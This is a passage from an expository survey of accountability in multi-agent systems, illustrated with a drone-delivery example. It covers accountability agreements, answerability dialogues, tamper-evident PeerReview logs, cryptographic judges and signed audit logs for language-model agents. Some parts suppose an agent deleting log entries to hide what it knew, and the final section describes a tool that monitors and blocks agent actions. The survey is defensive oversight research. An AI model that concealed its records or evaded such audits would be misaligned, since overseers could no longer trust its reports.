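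Baldoni and colleagues build this accountability as a tree. The supervisor's agreement with the user's agent is at the root, and the branches follow the parts of the workflow. The branch for the filling ends in this agreement:

AA(filler, supervisor, takeCup ∧ enableFiller, fillCup)

Once the cup and the filler are in place, the supervisor may ask the filler about the filling. The branch stops there because the filler is responsible for that step. Every other branch must also end with an agent responsible for its step, so for any step, a chain of agreements runs from the agent that performs it up to the user's agent.

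If a filling fails, the filler can therefore give its account to the supervisor, which can start the recovery and explain the failure to the user's agent. A second proposition is that whenever the tree is complete, the account of a failure is available to the agent in charge of the recovery. Without an agreement between the packager and the supervisor, the supervisor would still have to answer the user's questions about lids but would have nothing to base an answer on. The group has described a software tool that checks a set of agreements for such gaps.

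### From agreements to programs

An agreement has an effect only if it changes what agents try to do. In the 2023 journal paper, Baldoni and colleagues link agreements to goals through five rules.

| Rule | When it applies | The agent's new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Be-Accountable | The account-taker has made a legitimate request | Produce the account |
| Auditing | An agent needs information for one of its goals and has the right to ask for it | Ask for the account |
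| Activate | The agent needs the information, but its right to ask depends on a condition that it can bring about | Bring about the condition |
| Alert | The account-giver has failed at a goal that an active agreement covers | Report the failure without waiting for a question |
| Treatment | An account has arrived that calls for action | Deal with what it describes |

At the bakery, Sheila prices the bread by the type of flour, but she doesn't know which flour Bart, the baker, used. She gets the owner's authorisation (Activate), then asks Bart (Auditing). If Bart doesn't know, he asks Mike, who kneaded the dough. Nothing has gone wrong here, which shows that the structure can also carry ordinary information. Bart remains accountable after answering, and Sheila can ask him again.

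The group implemented these ideas in JaCaMo, a platform for programming agents together with their shared environment and their organisation. JaCaMo agents commit to bundles of goals called missions, and the platform issues an obligation when it is time to pursue a goal. Baldoni and colleagues made asking for an account, giving one and acting on one into goals. The platform blocks a request that comes too early or from an agent whose mission doesn't include asking, but an agent asked for an account can ignore its obligation to answer.

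The fullest demonstration is a factory cell in which a feed belt, a rotating table, a two-armed robot, a press and a depot belt produce metal plates. Baldoni and colleagues programmed responses to three disturbances:

- If a delivery of plates is late, the robot asks the feed belt how many plates are left. With ten or fewer left, it has to slow production. It runs at 70 per cent of normal speed while at least five remain and at 30 per cent with two to four, and it stops when there is one or none.
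- If the table fails to rise, the robot asks which of its two motors has stopped. It then notifies the repair staff and pauses the cell.
- If the press slows down because it senses a person nearby, the robot asks for the reason and the person's position. It orders an emergency stop if the person is too close.

In another example, from the 2023 paper, a contractor fails to prepare a building site and reports an error code. If the code stands for a flood, an engineer's agent has the water removed and construction continues. If it stands for archaeological remains, the engineer's agent has them removed and the contractor tries again.

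These programs show that the scheme can run on an existing platform and that an agent can pass a problem to another agent better placed to solve it. Baldoni and colleagues say that accountability adds no significant computational overhead, though they give no timings. They wrote the failures and the treatments themselves, and they don't compare the same system with and without accounts. The programs therefore provide little evidence of how often such a structure would help a system recover from failures in practice.

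### The drone's silence

In the delivery example, this view focuses on 16:20, when a report from D could still have saved the delivery. By the time S asks its question, nobody can repair the delay.

One way to obtain the report would be to copy an agreement that Baldoni and colleagues wrote for two truck drivers. If one driver is late, the other may ask why and request a list of roads to avoid. But C would have had no reason to question D until the drone was overdue, by which time it may well have been too late to send a van.

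The Alert rule suits the case better, because C wouldn't have to ask:

AA(D, C, D's flight fails, D's flight)

When D declares at 16:20 that its flight has failed, the platform requires it to report the closure. Once D has reported it, C must deal with the problem, which it can do by sending a van while there is still time.

This still requires D to recognise and declare the failure. A drone agent that waits for the route to reopen may not consider its flight a failure until much later. The designer can avoid this problem by making H's closure of the route the condition for the report. D's obligation to report would then arise at 16:20, even if D still expected to complete the flight. This works only if H belongs to the same organisation or the platform has some other way to register the closure.

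Under the fourth ADOPT principle, D isn't accountable for not reporting the closure, because it never accepted the task of reporting closures. The fault lies in the design of the organisation, which gave C a duty to explain the delivery to S but no agreement through which to learn about the flight. Chopra and Singh would fill this gap by having the drone's operator promise to notify the carrier. The reporting structure would also specify a format for D's message and require C to act on it.

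### Where planned repair falls short

Baldoni and colleagues describe robustness as acceptable behaviour despite "unforeseen, abnormal, or stressful conditions", but their formal results cover only known disturbances. A recovery strategy needs an account that the designer wrote in advance. For example, if the contractor at the building site finds an unexploded bomb, neither of the two planned treatments fits.

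The designer has to anticipate the kind of failure, but each agent decides while the system is running how to deal with it. For example, an engineer's agent that has to drain a site can choose its own method. An account can also be useful without a planned treatment, because it at least alerts another agent to the problem. This makes the scheme more flexible than a fixed list of repairs, but an agent that receives an unexpected account still has to work out what to do.

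The scheme also requires the agents to share a view of the task. If Carol's job is the workflow spackle · paint, Bob's dark spackle completes the first step and leaves paint as the remainder, just as white spackle would. No event reveals the problem until Alice fails to paint. In their 2018 paper, Baldoni and colleagues accept that accountability is impossible without shared meanings and expect the organisation to supply them. That expectation is reasonable for a factory, where one designer can define every event, but harder to meet in an open system, where the shop, the carrier and the dispatcher may disagree about what counts as notice of a closure.

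An agent may also choose not to report. The tree shows that the filler can know what happened to the cup, but not that the filler will report it truthfully or at all. The fallen tree is a good argument against punishing an agent that tried and failed, but a much weaker one against punishing an agent that could have sent a message and didn't. The group's model allows sanctions when agents violate norms, so these papers don't rule out a penalty for withholding an account.

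Finally, the account-taker has little opportunity to challenge the accounts it receives. The 2018 paper kept a judgment phase, although it left out sanctions because they depend on the field of application. The later papers replace judging the agent with treating the problem. Baldoni and colleagues reply in part that account-takers interpret accounts and may combine them with information from elsewhere. They also see their work as complementary to that of Cranefield and colleagues on how an agent composes its answers. Under Baldoni and colleagues' scheme, S can ask C about the delivery as often as it likes, but it cannot object that C should have kept track of the drone.

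## The view that accountability is a skill each agent must have

S can object that C should have kept track of the drone only if the two agents can argue with each other. Cranefield and Oren want to build agents that can do this. They credit Baldoni and colleagues with a sound way to implement the information phase, but one suited to agents that are fairly alike, share a view of the task and can settle matters with a single report. In an open system, the shop, the carrier and the drone's operator each have their own software, and no designer has fixed who asks what or in which order. Each agent must therefore work out for itself when it owes an account, what to put in it, when to demand one and what to do with the answer.

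These skills can benefit the agent that has them. An agent that expects to answer for a task has a reason to prioritize it, and has a chance to explain if the task fails for reasons beyond its control. Other agents can benefit too, because an accountability dialogue can end with one agent sending another a better plan or rule.

Accountability also has a drawback among people. According to Cranefield and Oren, the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen observed that people who expect to answer for their decisions become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. Cranefield and Oren attribute this to human psychology, and think that rational agents able to reason about accountability should avoid it. That seems doubtful, because if D incurs a penalty for a late delivery and gains nothing from an early one, caution is rational even without a human bias.

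### Five abilities of an account-giver

In earlier work, Cranefield and colleagues listed the properties that an agent needs in order to be accountable. The first four apply to every accountable agent, and the last applies when the agent's actions affect people.

- An expectation-aware agent understands what others may demand of it and plans accordingly. Before take-off, D would know that C may ask about the flight and may penalise a failure.
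- An answerable agent can reply to questions about its past decisions, within an agreed scope, from a party entitled to ask them.
- An argumentative agent can keep up a longer exchange in which the two sides challenge and justify beliefs, plans, norms and values.
- A meta-cognitive agent can change its own reasoning as a result of such an exchange. D might adopt a new rule about which delays to report, or a new way of choosing between plans.
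- A value-aware agent knows which human values matter most to the people it serves. D would treat medicine for a waiting patient differently from a box of books.

"Meta-cognitive" here means only that D must be able to make changes when an accountability process calls for them. D doesn't have to monitor its own thinking. In an open system, where C and D have different owners, this ability carries a risk, because a drone that rewrote its rules whenever a customer complained would be easy to exploit. So D must also be able to defend a rule and refuse to change it.

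### The duty to answer, term by term

Cranefield and colleagues worked out only answerability in formal terms. They give the duty to reply six terms:

answerable(*ag*, *at*, *QL*, *S*, *δt*, *rt*)

The *S* here stands for the scope, not the shop's agent. The two parties have to agree on all six, as C and D might before the flight.

| Term | Meaning | Example for C and D |
|---|---|---|
| *ag* | The account-giver | D |
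| *at* | The account-taker | C |
| *QL* | The query language, in which the account-taker must phrase its questions | Questions about what D did or didn't do, and why |
| *S* | The scope | The medicine flight |
| *δt* | How far back the questions may reach | 2 hours |
| *rt* | The time allowed for a reply | 10 minutes |

The duty covers every question *q* and begins when two conditions hold. The first, PREV(ask(*at*, *ag*, *q*)), means that C has just asked D the question. The second is that the question is in the agreed language and concerns the flight. D must then send a valid reply before now + *rt*, where "now" is the moment when both conditions become true.

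The query language and the scope restrict C's questions in different ways. C may be able to phrase a question about D's other customers, but the question falls outside the scope. If the language allowed only yes-or-no questions, C couldn't ask D for its reasons, even about the medicine flight. Cranefield and colleagues would also let argumentative agents make assertions, for example that another plan would have been better.

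### A valid reply about the closure

Cranefield and colleagues assume that the two parties already share an understanding of what counts as a valid reply, but they propose one possible test. It treats the trace as a set of facts. Suppose that C questions D at 17:30, and that D's trace for the previous two hours contains four facts about the flight:

1. The route closed at 16:20.
2. D expected the closure to delay the flight by 45 minutes.
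3. D had a rule to report a delay only if it was longer than 60 minutes.
4. D's battery was at 70 per cent.

C asks what D decided about reporting the closure. Formally, a question is a statement with a blank, here "D's decision about the report was *x*", and an answer fills it in. The answer "send no report" follows from facts 1 to 3, because 45 minutes is less than 60.

The test has one condition for replies without an answer and another for replies with one. If the relevant part of the trace doesn't imply any answer, D may validly reply ⊥, meaning that it has none. Otherwise, D must give an answer that the trace implies, together with some facts from the trace as reasons. The remaining facts must not be enough to imply the answer without those reasons. In symbols, with τ for the relevant part of the trace and σ(*q*) for the question with its blank filled in:

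τ ⊨ σ(*q*), and τ = reasons ∪ rest, and rest ⊭ σ(*q*)

The sign ⊨ means "implies", and no fact may appear in both "reasons" and "rest". D could try several replies, all with the answer "send no report".

| Reasons in the reply | Do the remaining facts still imply the answer? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Battery level | Yes | No |
| Closure | No | Yes |
| Expected delay | No | Yes |
| Closure, expected delay and rule | No | Yes |
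| All four facts | No | Yes |

D must therefore include at least one of the first three facts. It can't mention only the battery, but it can say that it sent no report because the route closed, which would baffle C. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't fully determine which reasons to give, and expect the two agents to fill the gaps through further questions. A stricter test could require the reasons to imply the answer by themselves. D would then have to state all of the first three facts, including the 60-minute rule, which C most needs to know.

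D can also pass the test by sending everything. Cranefield and Oren point out that this leaves the analysis to the account-taker, and that a person is unlikely to have the time or attention for it. In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied a way to shorten explanations from agents built around beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). In one example, an agent that fetches coffee needs a staff card to use the kitchen. Asked why it took its own card, the agent gives six reasons. Asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, it says that it had its own card and preferred to use that one. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the shorter answers, and that in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. A good account-giver therefore needs to know who is asking, since a software account-taker might cope well with a full trace.

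D can't use ⊥ to cover up poor record-keeping, because the test covers everything that went into D's reasoning during the period, whether or not D stored it. The length of the period matters, though. If C could ask about only the past hour, the relevant trace would begin at 16:30, and D could validly reply that it had no answer about a decision it made at 16:20.

### What the drone has to record

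Storing every step of D's reasoning would be wasteful, so D or its designer has to choose a filter that keeps only part of the trace. Cranefield and colleagues call this a projection function. It is good enough for a given scope if, for every trace D might produce, every question within the scope gets the same answer from the filtered trace as from the full one. D must therefore store its delay estimates even for flights that go well, since it can't know in advance which flight C will ask about.

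| Questions within the scope | What D must store |
|---|---|
| Which messages did you send? | Each message and its time |
| Why did you report a closure, or fail to? | Closures, expected delays and each check of the reporting rule, as well as the messages |
| Could you have flown another way? | All of the above, plus the other routes and what D knew about each |

The second row is needed to explain D's silence. A log of D's actions would have no entry at 16:20, because D checked its rule, found that 45 minutes fell short of 60 and did nothing. Cranefield and colleagues therefore include failed checks and rejected options in the full trace.

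Cranefield and Oren note that the two sides may disagree about what is relevant, and that it may be unclear how much detail to record or how often to check for changes in the world. Privacy can also be a problem when an agent works for several parties at once. If D carries another carrier's parcel on the same flight, a full record of its choices could reveal that carrier's business to C. Cranefield and Oren suspect that there may be no provably correct choice, and that an organisation may have to set rules on what its members record.

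### Deciding whether to ask

An account-taker first needs to know whether anything went wrong. Cranefield and Oren argue for judging whether performance was good enough rather than whether it was the best possible. If a taxi driver estimates that a trip to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes and it takes 25, the passenger has no grounds for complaint, even though 20 minutes was possible. Similarly, S would have no reason to question C about medicine that arrived at 16:55, even if C could have delivered it by 16:40.

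Even adequate standards leave difficult choices. A delivery can arrive on time with damaged goods, so S has to decide how to weigh punctuality against damage. S may also have chosen the 17:00 deadline assuming the air route would stay open, while C has to plan for closures. If an inquiry shows that a standard was unrealistic, S should relax it, but not so readily that C can lower the standard by failing repeatedly.

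Even a clear failure may not be worth an inquiry. Suppose that questioning D costs C 5, counting time and effort, and that there is a 0.3 chance of finding a fix that would save C 40 on later deliveries. The expected gain is:

0.3 × 40 − 5 = 7

C should ask, as it should whenever the chance of a fix is above 5/40, or 0.125. But suppose the 40 is the total benefit to all the carriers that use D, and C's own share is only 10. C's expected gain is then 0.3 × 10 − 5 = −2, so C would not ask, even though an inquiry would be worthwhile for the carriers as a group. This is a good reason for an organisation to require an inquiry after certain failures. Cranefield and Oren allow for such a requirement.

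The arithmetic is easy, but C needs a source for the numbers. Cranefield and Oren concede that predictions of the wider benefits often rest on speculative models or rules of thumb. They suggest reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its past choices. That could work for late parcels, which are common and similar to one another, but rare disasters would give the agent few cases to learn from.

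### Arguing over the answer

Once C knows about the 60-minute rule, it can object that a 45-minute delay was bound to make the drone miss the 17:00 deadline, because the drone was still in the air at 16:20. C can also ask what D would have done if the limit had been 30 minutes. D would have to rerun its reasoning with the new limit, and would find that it would have reported the closure at 16:20. C would then know that a different rule would have saved the delivery. Cranefield and Oren consider such what-if questions necessary because the debate is meant to improve future conduct as well as explain the past.

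C also has to defend itself to S, and appealing to best practice may help. Any plan can fail through bad luck, but an account-taker that always accepted bad luck as an excuse would never find fault with anyone. Cranefield and Oren describe how human institutions deal with this. A city council may build its storm drains to cope with a once-in-20-years storm. If the worst storm in a century floods the city, the council has a better defence if other cities build to the same standard.

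C could likewise argue that carriers normally rely on the dispatcher for news of closures. S might reply that good carriers contact their drones every 10 minutes. If C had done that, it would have learned of the closure by 16:30, just in time to send a van. The argument would then depend on what other carriers do, which neither agent's trace can show. An appeal to best practice also protects everyone in a trade whose usual practice is poor. Cranefield and Oren leave open how agents should represent best practice and how accountability processes might change it.

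The agents also need rules for taking turns. Cranefield and Oren point to dialogue games, which are sets of rules about who may say what at each stage of an exchange. A suitable game would need to be flexible, because C might begin by seeking information, then investigate the failure jointly with D, and end by trying to persuade D to change its rule.

### Judgment and remedies

After the debate, the account-taker decides whether the account-giver is liable for the poor result. If so, it may impose a sanction. Cranefield and Oren want the account-taker to consider earlier judgments so that it treats similar cases alike. The choice of remedy depends only partly on liability, because an account-giver that did nothing wrong may still need to change how it works.

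Redress is the most common of Gibbons's four remedies, and the van provided it here, although late. S might also ask for its delivery fee back as compensation, or impose a sanction by giving C less work. All three remedies respond to what has already happened.

A guarantee of non-repetition is a longer-term measure. Gibbons's examples for public services include better laws, planning and training, new monitoring, and full public disclosure of the truth. For D, the guarantee could be a rule to report any closure that would make a delivery miss its deadline. C has to weigh the burden of the extra messages against the risk of another late delivery, and decide whether to ask D to follow this rule on every flight or only for urgent goods.

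### An earthquake and three inquiries

Cranefield and Oren use a fictional earthquake to show how these parts fit together. A supply robot is heading to an area where a rescue robot is working. It gets in the rescue robot's way, so it agrees to take another route, which adds an hour. It then encounters a hazard that is not on its map, and a debris robot has to help. The supplies are now several more hours late, and the wounded people waiting for them are in much worse condition.

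The human operator asks the supply robot why it didn't take the direct route, checks the answer with the rescue robot and accepts it. The operator then asks why the supply robot didn't request a special mapping flight. Its rules allowed a request only if the mission had a priority above 5 and the map was at least a day old. The mission's priority was high enough, but the map was only two hours old.

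The operator orders three remedies:

- The large delivery drone takes supplies to the wounded.
- All robots may now request a mapping flight in an earthquake if their map is at least an hour old.
- The mapping drones fly more often for a week, which they manage by postponing maintenance checks.

The next day, a mapping drone crashes in the cold, and after a second inquiry every drone has to adopt a better battery check. A few days later, several more mapping drones stop working. The operator's supervisor traces the fault to the postponed maintenance, which was the operator's remedy for the first failure. The operator hadn't asked a technician what would happen if the drones went without their checks, so the supervisor makes that consultation compulsory.

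The story is a good argument for continuing to question agents after their first answer. The supply robot followed its rules correctly, so a search for a rule-breaker would have found nobody. The operator discovered the unsuitable rule only by asking why the robot hadn't used an available option. But the robots in the story only give accounts. People make all the demands and judgments, including whether to open an inquiry, whether to accept an excuse and which remedy to choose, so the example illustrates only half of what Cranefield and Oren want agents to do.

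It also shows how rules accumulate. Each inquiry adds at least one rule, and only the extra mapping has an end date. Cranefield and Oren admit that perhaps only the drones from warm countries needed the new battery check. They compare the danger to what happens at universities, where academic staff complain that they must submit more and more documents for approval. Software account-takers could make this worse, since they can open inquiries and issue rules much faster than a university committee. Cranefield and Oren consider how to target remedies at the agents that need them an open research problem.

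### What researchers have built

Software can already carry out some of the debate. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) describes a Python system in which two software agents run the same sort of program and then question each other about a past action. In one example, a robot on Mars fails to drive on from a waypoint. The agents agree that it had reached the waypoint and meant to continue, but disagree about whether the ground was safe. The dialogue ends when the robot explains that it had perceived the ground to be unsafe.

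Dennis and Oren proved that such dialogues always end. They also proved that if the two records differ about an action, some dialogue will find the source of the difference. The source may be something only one agent perceived, a plan one of them lacks, or a difference in which plan takes priority. The proofs assume that both agents apply the program's rules correctly.

In the delivery example, C might believe that D had a plan to report every closure. The dialogue would run as follows:

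1. C asks why D didn't report the closure.
2. D asks why C thinks it should have.
3. C names the plan that it believes D had.
4. D replies that it has no such plan.

The dialogue ends here because the two agents have found their disagreement. The next step would be for C to argue that D should have such a plan. Dennis and Oren's system stops before that argument, and they leave the question of how the agents should revise their beliefs to future work.

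More recently, *AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, added two message types, AskWhy and TellWhy, that let one agent ask another to explain a past action and receive an answer. Their prototype builds the explanation from a time-stamped trace of what the agent did. A cleaning robot might explain that it picked up some rubbish because it believed the rubbish was there, wanted to take it to the bin and preferred doing so to exploring further. These messages would let C ask D about its flight without a person in between.

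Such work is still unusual. Beaumont, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents*, found that most explanation research focuses on explaining to people. They set out a plan for agents that explain themselves to other agents, but left the implementation for later.

Cranefield and Oren suggest using language models as advisers in the less structured parts of the process, which are the debate, the judgment and the choice of remedy, because the models' training data must contain many examples of people holding one another to account. Such an adviser might invent facts, so Cranefield and Oren call for tests of how well the models do.

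*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested something close to the argumentative ability. Nine language models responded to 200 moral dilemmas with no clear right answer. Another model identified the type of argument in each response and asked the critical questions for that type. Two judge models then scored the answers, and people settled any disagreement about whether a defence had failed.

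About 18 per cent of the scored defences failed on at least one criterion. The rate for individual models ranged from 1 to 55 per cent, and two of the nine models accounted for two thirds of the failures. The models rarely contradicted themselves and more often weakened a claim after the judge questioned it. Henselmans and colleagues point out that this can be a legitimate step towards agreement when the other side can accept or reject the concession. For example, if D concedes under questioning that 60 minutes is too long a limit for medicine, C has achieved its goal in the debate.

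These results suggest that some language models can already defend a position under questioning. But the models were defending moral opinions, which didn't require them to consult a record of their own conduct, and nobody could demand a remedy from them. The results also leave open whether the models gave their real reasons.

In 2026, Cranefield and Oren were still proposing a testbed for comparing accountable agents. It might simulate an earthquake rescue and test one skill at a time, such as judging whether an account explains what happened or deciding when to open an inquiry, while scripts handle everything else. Researchers would then run the whole process in a world that gradually becomes more complex, to see whether accountability keeps the system working well. If they also ran the same agents without inquiries, they could see whether the improvements were worth the time spent on questions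 and the growing number of rules.

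## The view that accountability is proof of who broke the rules

D writes its own trace, so if C asks about the flight, D could delete the entry showing that it learned of the closure at 16:20, and C would have no way to tell. Even if D is honest, it can't prove that it deleted nothing.

Many researchers in distributed systems and cryptography start from this lack of trust. They call a system accountable if others can identify a rule-breaker using evidence that third parties can check, and if nobody can frame a party that followed the rules. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026), a catalogue of security properties for protocol-verification software, describes accountability as the property that lets people identify who is responsible after a security goal is violated.

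*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a general system built on this principle for networks whose computers, called nodes, have different owners. The paper counts a node as faulty if it departs from its protocol for any reason, such as a hardware failure, a break-in or tampering by its owner. The same researchers had already argued in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* that this approach can settle disputes in which two nodes accuse each other of failing.

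### A log that its owner can't rewrite

Each PeerReview node logs every message it sends or receives. Entry *k* has a sequence number *s*, a type *t* and some content *c*. The node also computes a hash for each entry, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the underlying data changes:

*h*ₖ = hash( *h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *s*ₖ ‖ *t*ₖ ‖ hash(*c*ₖ) )

The sign ‖ joins pieces of data. Because each hash includes the one before it, *h*ₖ depends on the whole log up to entry *k*. If a node alters entry 3, every hash from the third onwards changes.

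A node could still alter an entry and recompute the hashes, so it also has to commit to them as it goes. Whenever it sends a message, it attaches an authenticator, which is a signed statement of the entry's sequence number and hash. The receiver logs the message and returns its own authenticator. Each side then has proof that the other logged the exchange. Neither can invent a message from the other, because an entry for a received message must include the sender's authenticator.

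Suppose H works through a console that runs PeerReview. The console sends C a weather bulletin at 16:40, which is entry 8 in its log, and the closure notice at 16:50, which is entry 9. If H later claims to have sent the notice at 16:22, C can produce the authenticator for entry 8. H would need a log that has the notice before the bulletin but still matches the hash the console signed, and a good hash function makes such a log practically impossible to construct. The authenticator therefore proves that the notice came after the bulletin. To prove that the bulletin went out at 16:40, the parties also need clocks that roughly agree.

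A dishonest node might keep two logs. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a server with 10 units of storage grants 5 to one client and 8 to another. Each grant looks proper to the client that receives it, and the server could show each client a log that leaves out the other grant. PeerReview prevents this by having nodes forward the authenticators they receive from the server to its witnesses, a set of other nodes. The witnesses then demand a single log that matches all the authenticators.

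### Witnesses, replay and verdicts

Witnesses also check whether a node behaved correctly. An audit has five steps:

1. The witness asks the node for all log entries since the last audit.
2. It recomputes the hashes and compares them with the ones the node signed. A mismatch proves that the node tampered with its log.
3. It starts a copy of the reference program, which is the software that the node is supposed to run, from a saved state.
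4. It feeds the copy the inputs in the log and compares the copy's outputs with the outputs in the log.
5. If they differ, it keeps the log segment and the authenticator as evidence, and any other node can repeat the check.

The reference program serves as the rulebook, so nobody has to write a separate description of correct behaviour.

A node that doesn't answer is harder to judge, because it may only be slow. PeerReview therefore has three verdicts. A node is "trusted" by default, "suspected" while it leaves a message or a challenge unanswered, and "exposed" once there is proof against it. A suspected node can clear itself by answering, but exposure is permanent.

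Haeberlen and colleagues prove that no correct node is ever exposed or permanently suspected. They also prove that if a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, all correct nodes will eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one faulty node involved. For this to hold, every faulty node needs at least one correct witness, messages must eventually get through, and the programs must be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Each node also needs a lasting identity, since an exposed node could otherwise return under a new name.

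PeerReview can't check whether an input was true. A faulty weather station can report a gale when there is only a light breeze, and replaying its log won't reveal the error. PeerReview also checks only whether nodes follow the protocol, not whether they serve its purpose. Haeberlen and colleagues mention a shared storage system in which users choose how much space to contribute. A user who contributes nothing to such a system breaks no rule if the protocol allows zero as a choice.

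The same limits would affect the delivery. A replay would show that D followed the rules if D's reference program contains the 60-minute reporting rule. If H's console was supposed to send closure notices automatically, a replay would show that it malfunctioned by sending one 30 minutes after the closure. But if H had to press a button, the button press is an input, and the replay would show only that the console worked. To show that H was late, C would have to check the log directly against the five-minute rule. Haeberlen and colleagues allow such checks when a system has a formal specification.

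### What the evidence costs

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a file server, a video-streaming network and an email network.

| Measure | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for an empty request to the file server | 0.078 milliseconds | 1.624 milliseconds |
| File server capacity, with two witnesses per server | Full | About a third |
| Traffic per node in the email network, with five witnesses | 18.0 kilobits per second | 80.5 kilobits per second |

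Signatures caused most of the extra delay in the first row. Capacity fell to about a third because each server had to repeat the work of two others. However, servers that postponed their audits until quiet periods could handle short bursts at almost full speed. The logs needed little storage, since a year's log for an email node would fit in 125 gigabytes.

PeerReview also caught the faults the researchers planted. When three email nodes colluded to hide a stored object, it exposed them after their first false answer. In the streaming network, the other clients cut off a client that did not forward video. A client that forwarded video only when challenged still received most of the stream, but had to send more traffic than an honest client.

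The full guarantee requires more witnesses per node as a network grows. If up to a tenth of the nodes may be faulty, a network of 10,000 needs 1,000 witnesses per node to ensure that every faulty node has at least one correct witness. If a small risk is acceptable, ten are enough. Ten randomly chosen witnesses are all faulty with probability 0.1¹⁰, so the chance of this happening to any of the 10,000 nodes is about one in a million. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the email network could grow to about 130 nodes on home broadband under the full guarantee, and to more than 10,000 with small risks of this kind.

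The witnesses also have to be willing to do the work. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) addresses accountability among selfish nodes, a realistic concern when carriers would spend their own money to audit their competitors.

### A judge that is fair and complete

In *Accountability: Definition and Relationship to Verifiability*, the cryptographers Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) proposed a definition of accountability meant to apply to any protocol. They were concerned with parties that people have to trust to some extent, such as notaries and election authorities, who have a strong incentive to behave if others can hold them to account.

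Their definition includes a judge, which is a procedure that examines a run of the protocol and may blame some of the parties. As *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) describes it, the designer also supplies rules stating which parties the judge may blame if a given event occurs. The judge must meet two conditions:

- **Fairness:** the judge never blames a party that followed the protocol.
- **Completeness:** whenever one of the listed violations occurs, the judge blames someone as the rules require.

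A judge must be both fair and complete to be useful, since it could be fair just by never blaming anyone, or complete just by always blaming everyone.

Drăgan, Dupressoir and colleagues (2023), in *Machine-Checked Proofs of Accountability*, used a computer proof assistant to check a similar definition on an electronic voting system called sElect. In sElect, an authentication server signs each ballot and posts it on a public list. A series of mix servers then decrypts and reorders the ballots to hide who cast which vote. The judge looks for particular kinds of evidence:

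| Evidence | Whom the judge blames |
|---|---|
| A server's public key is invalid | The voting authority, for letting the election run |
| The public list has too many ballots, duplicates or the wrong order | The authentication server |
| A ballot with a valid signature is missing from the list | The authentication server |
| A ballot went into a mix server but did not come out | That mix server |

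Drăgan and colleagues proved that this judge never blames an honest party. It can miss a lost vote only if, very improbably, two voters make the same choice and their software picks the same random number, so that one ballot looks like a duplicate. They also found a few errors in an earlier published proof about sElect. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt had found unexpected weaknesses when they applied their own definition to protocols for voting, auctions and signing contracts. One of these protocols was unusable in practice until they repaired it.

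In *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting*, Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2021) explain why the voting researchers could not use PeerReview as it was. PeerReview treats any visible departure from the protocol as misbehaviour, which suits a network where witnesses can monitor everything relevant. In an election, this rule would require voters to avoid all other communication between casting their votes and the final count. Künnemann and colleagues therefore say that a party misbehaves only if its departure from the protocol causes a violation. Their definition of accountability leaves out punishment, which some other computer scientists use to define the term.

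This makes collusion difficult to handle. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) gives the example of a secret that two parties can reveal only together. Neither causes the leak alone, so the judge should blame the pair. Künnemann, Garg and Backes show that under realistic assumptions no protocol can identify every misbehaving party, because dishonest parties can make their actions depend on one another. Designers therefore have to settle for weaker guarantees. How much each party contributed to an outcome is a separate question.

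Many of these protocols also rely on a judge that everyone trusts. For the delivery, the city exchange might be that judge, but a carrier that suspected it of favouring rivals would have little reason to accept its verdict. PeerReview has an advantage here because any node can check the evidence itself.

### A hundred members and two decisions

In some systems, simple arithmetic is enough to prove guilt. Suppose the exchange has 100 members who vote on whether an air route is open in a given hour. A decision is valid once 67 members sign it, and no member may sign both "open" and "closed" for the same hour. One carrier then produces a decision with 67 signatures for "open", and another produces one with 67 signatures for "closed". The number of members who signed both is at least:

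67 + 67 − 100 = 34

An honest member would have signed only one of the two documents, so every member who signed both is guilty. Anyone who has both documents can read off their names, without replaying a log or asking anybody for an explanation.

The threshold of 67 fits a common limit in distributed systems, many of which work correctly as long as fewer than a third of their members are faulty. If 33 members are dishonest, the other 67 can still reach a decision without them, and the 33 are one too few to produce two conflicting decisions. If two decisions do conflict, the signatures identify at least 34 members, more than a third of the total, who broke the rule.

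The proof depends on several assumptions. The list of members must be fixed, and each member must have one key that nobody else can use. A member whose key is stolen will look guilty, and if one company secretly controls 34 memberships, the evidence will point to 34 culprits instead of one. The ban on signing both decisions must also have no exceptions. Some agreement protocols let members change their vote in a later round for a good reason, so two conflicting signatures may be innocent unless the protocol also requires members to prove their reasons. Finally, somebody has to see both documents, so nobody will discover the conflict if the two carriers never compare theirs.

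Even when all this holds, the method catches only members who contradict themselves. If 34 members refuse to vote, the remaining 66 can't reach a decision, but no signature proves that the 34 did anything wrong. If 67 members sign "open" when the dispatcher has closed the route, they haven't contradicted themselves either. The proof also arrives only after the conflicting decisions exist, and by then a drone may have taken off.

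### What carries over to language-model agents

Now suppose C is a language-model agent, a program in which a language model decides which tools to use and what to send to other agents. Signed, hash-chained logs work just as well here, because they don't depend on what kind of program writes the entries.

They also seem to add little delay. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Aegis that intercepts each action before the agent carries it out. Aegis checks the action against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed record. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, and its false positive rate on 500 harmless actions was 1.2 per cent.

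Replay is much less useful for language models. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two honest runs on the same input can differ. PeerReview handles randomness in ordinary programs by saving the number that starts the random sequence. That would help with a language model only if the witness could run exactly the same version of the model and reproduce its calculations, which few customers of a hosted model could do. Otherwise, the witness might expose an honest agent as faulty. A small version of this problem occurred when PeerReview flagged bugs in the email software that appeared during the original run or the replay, but not both.

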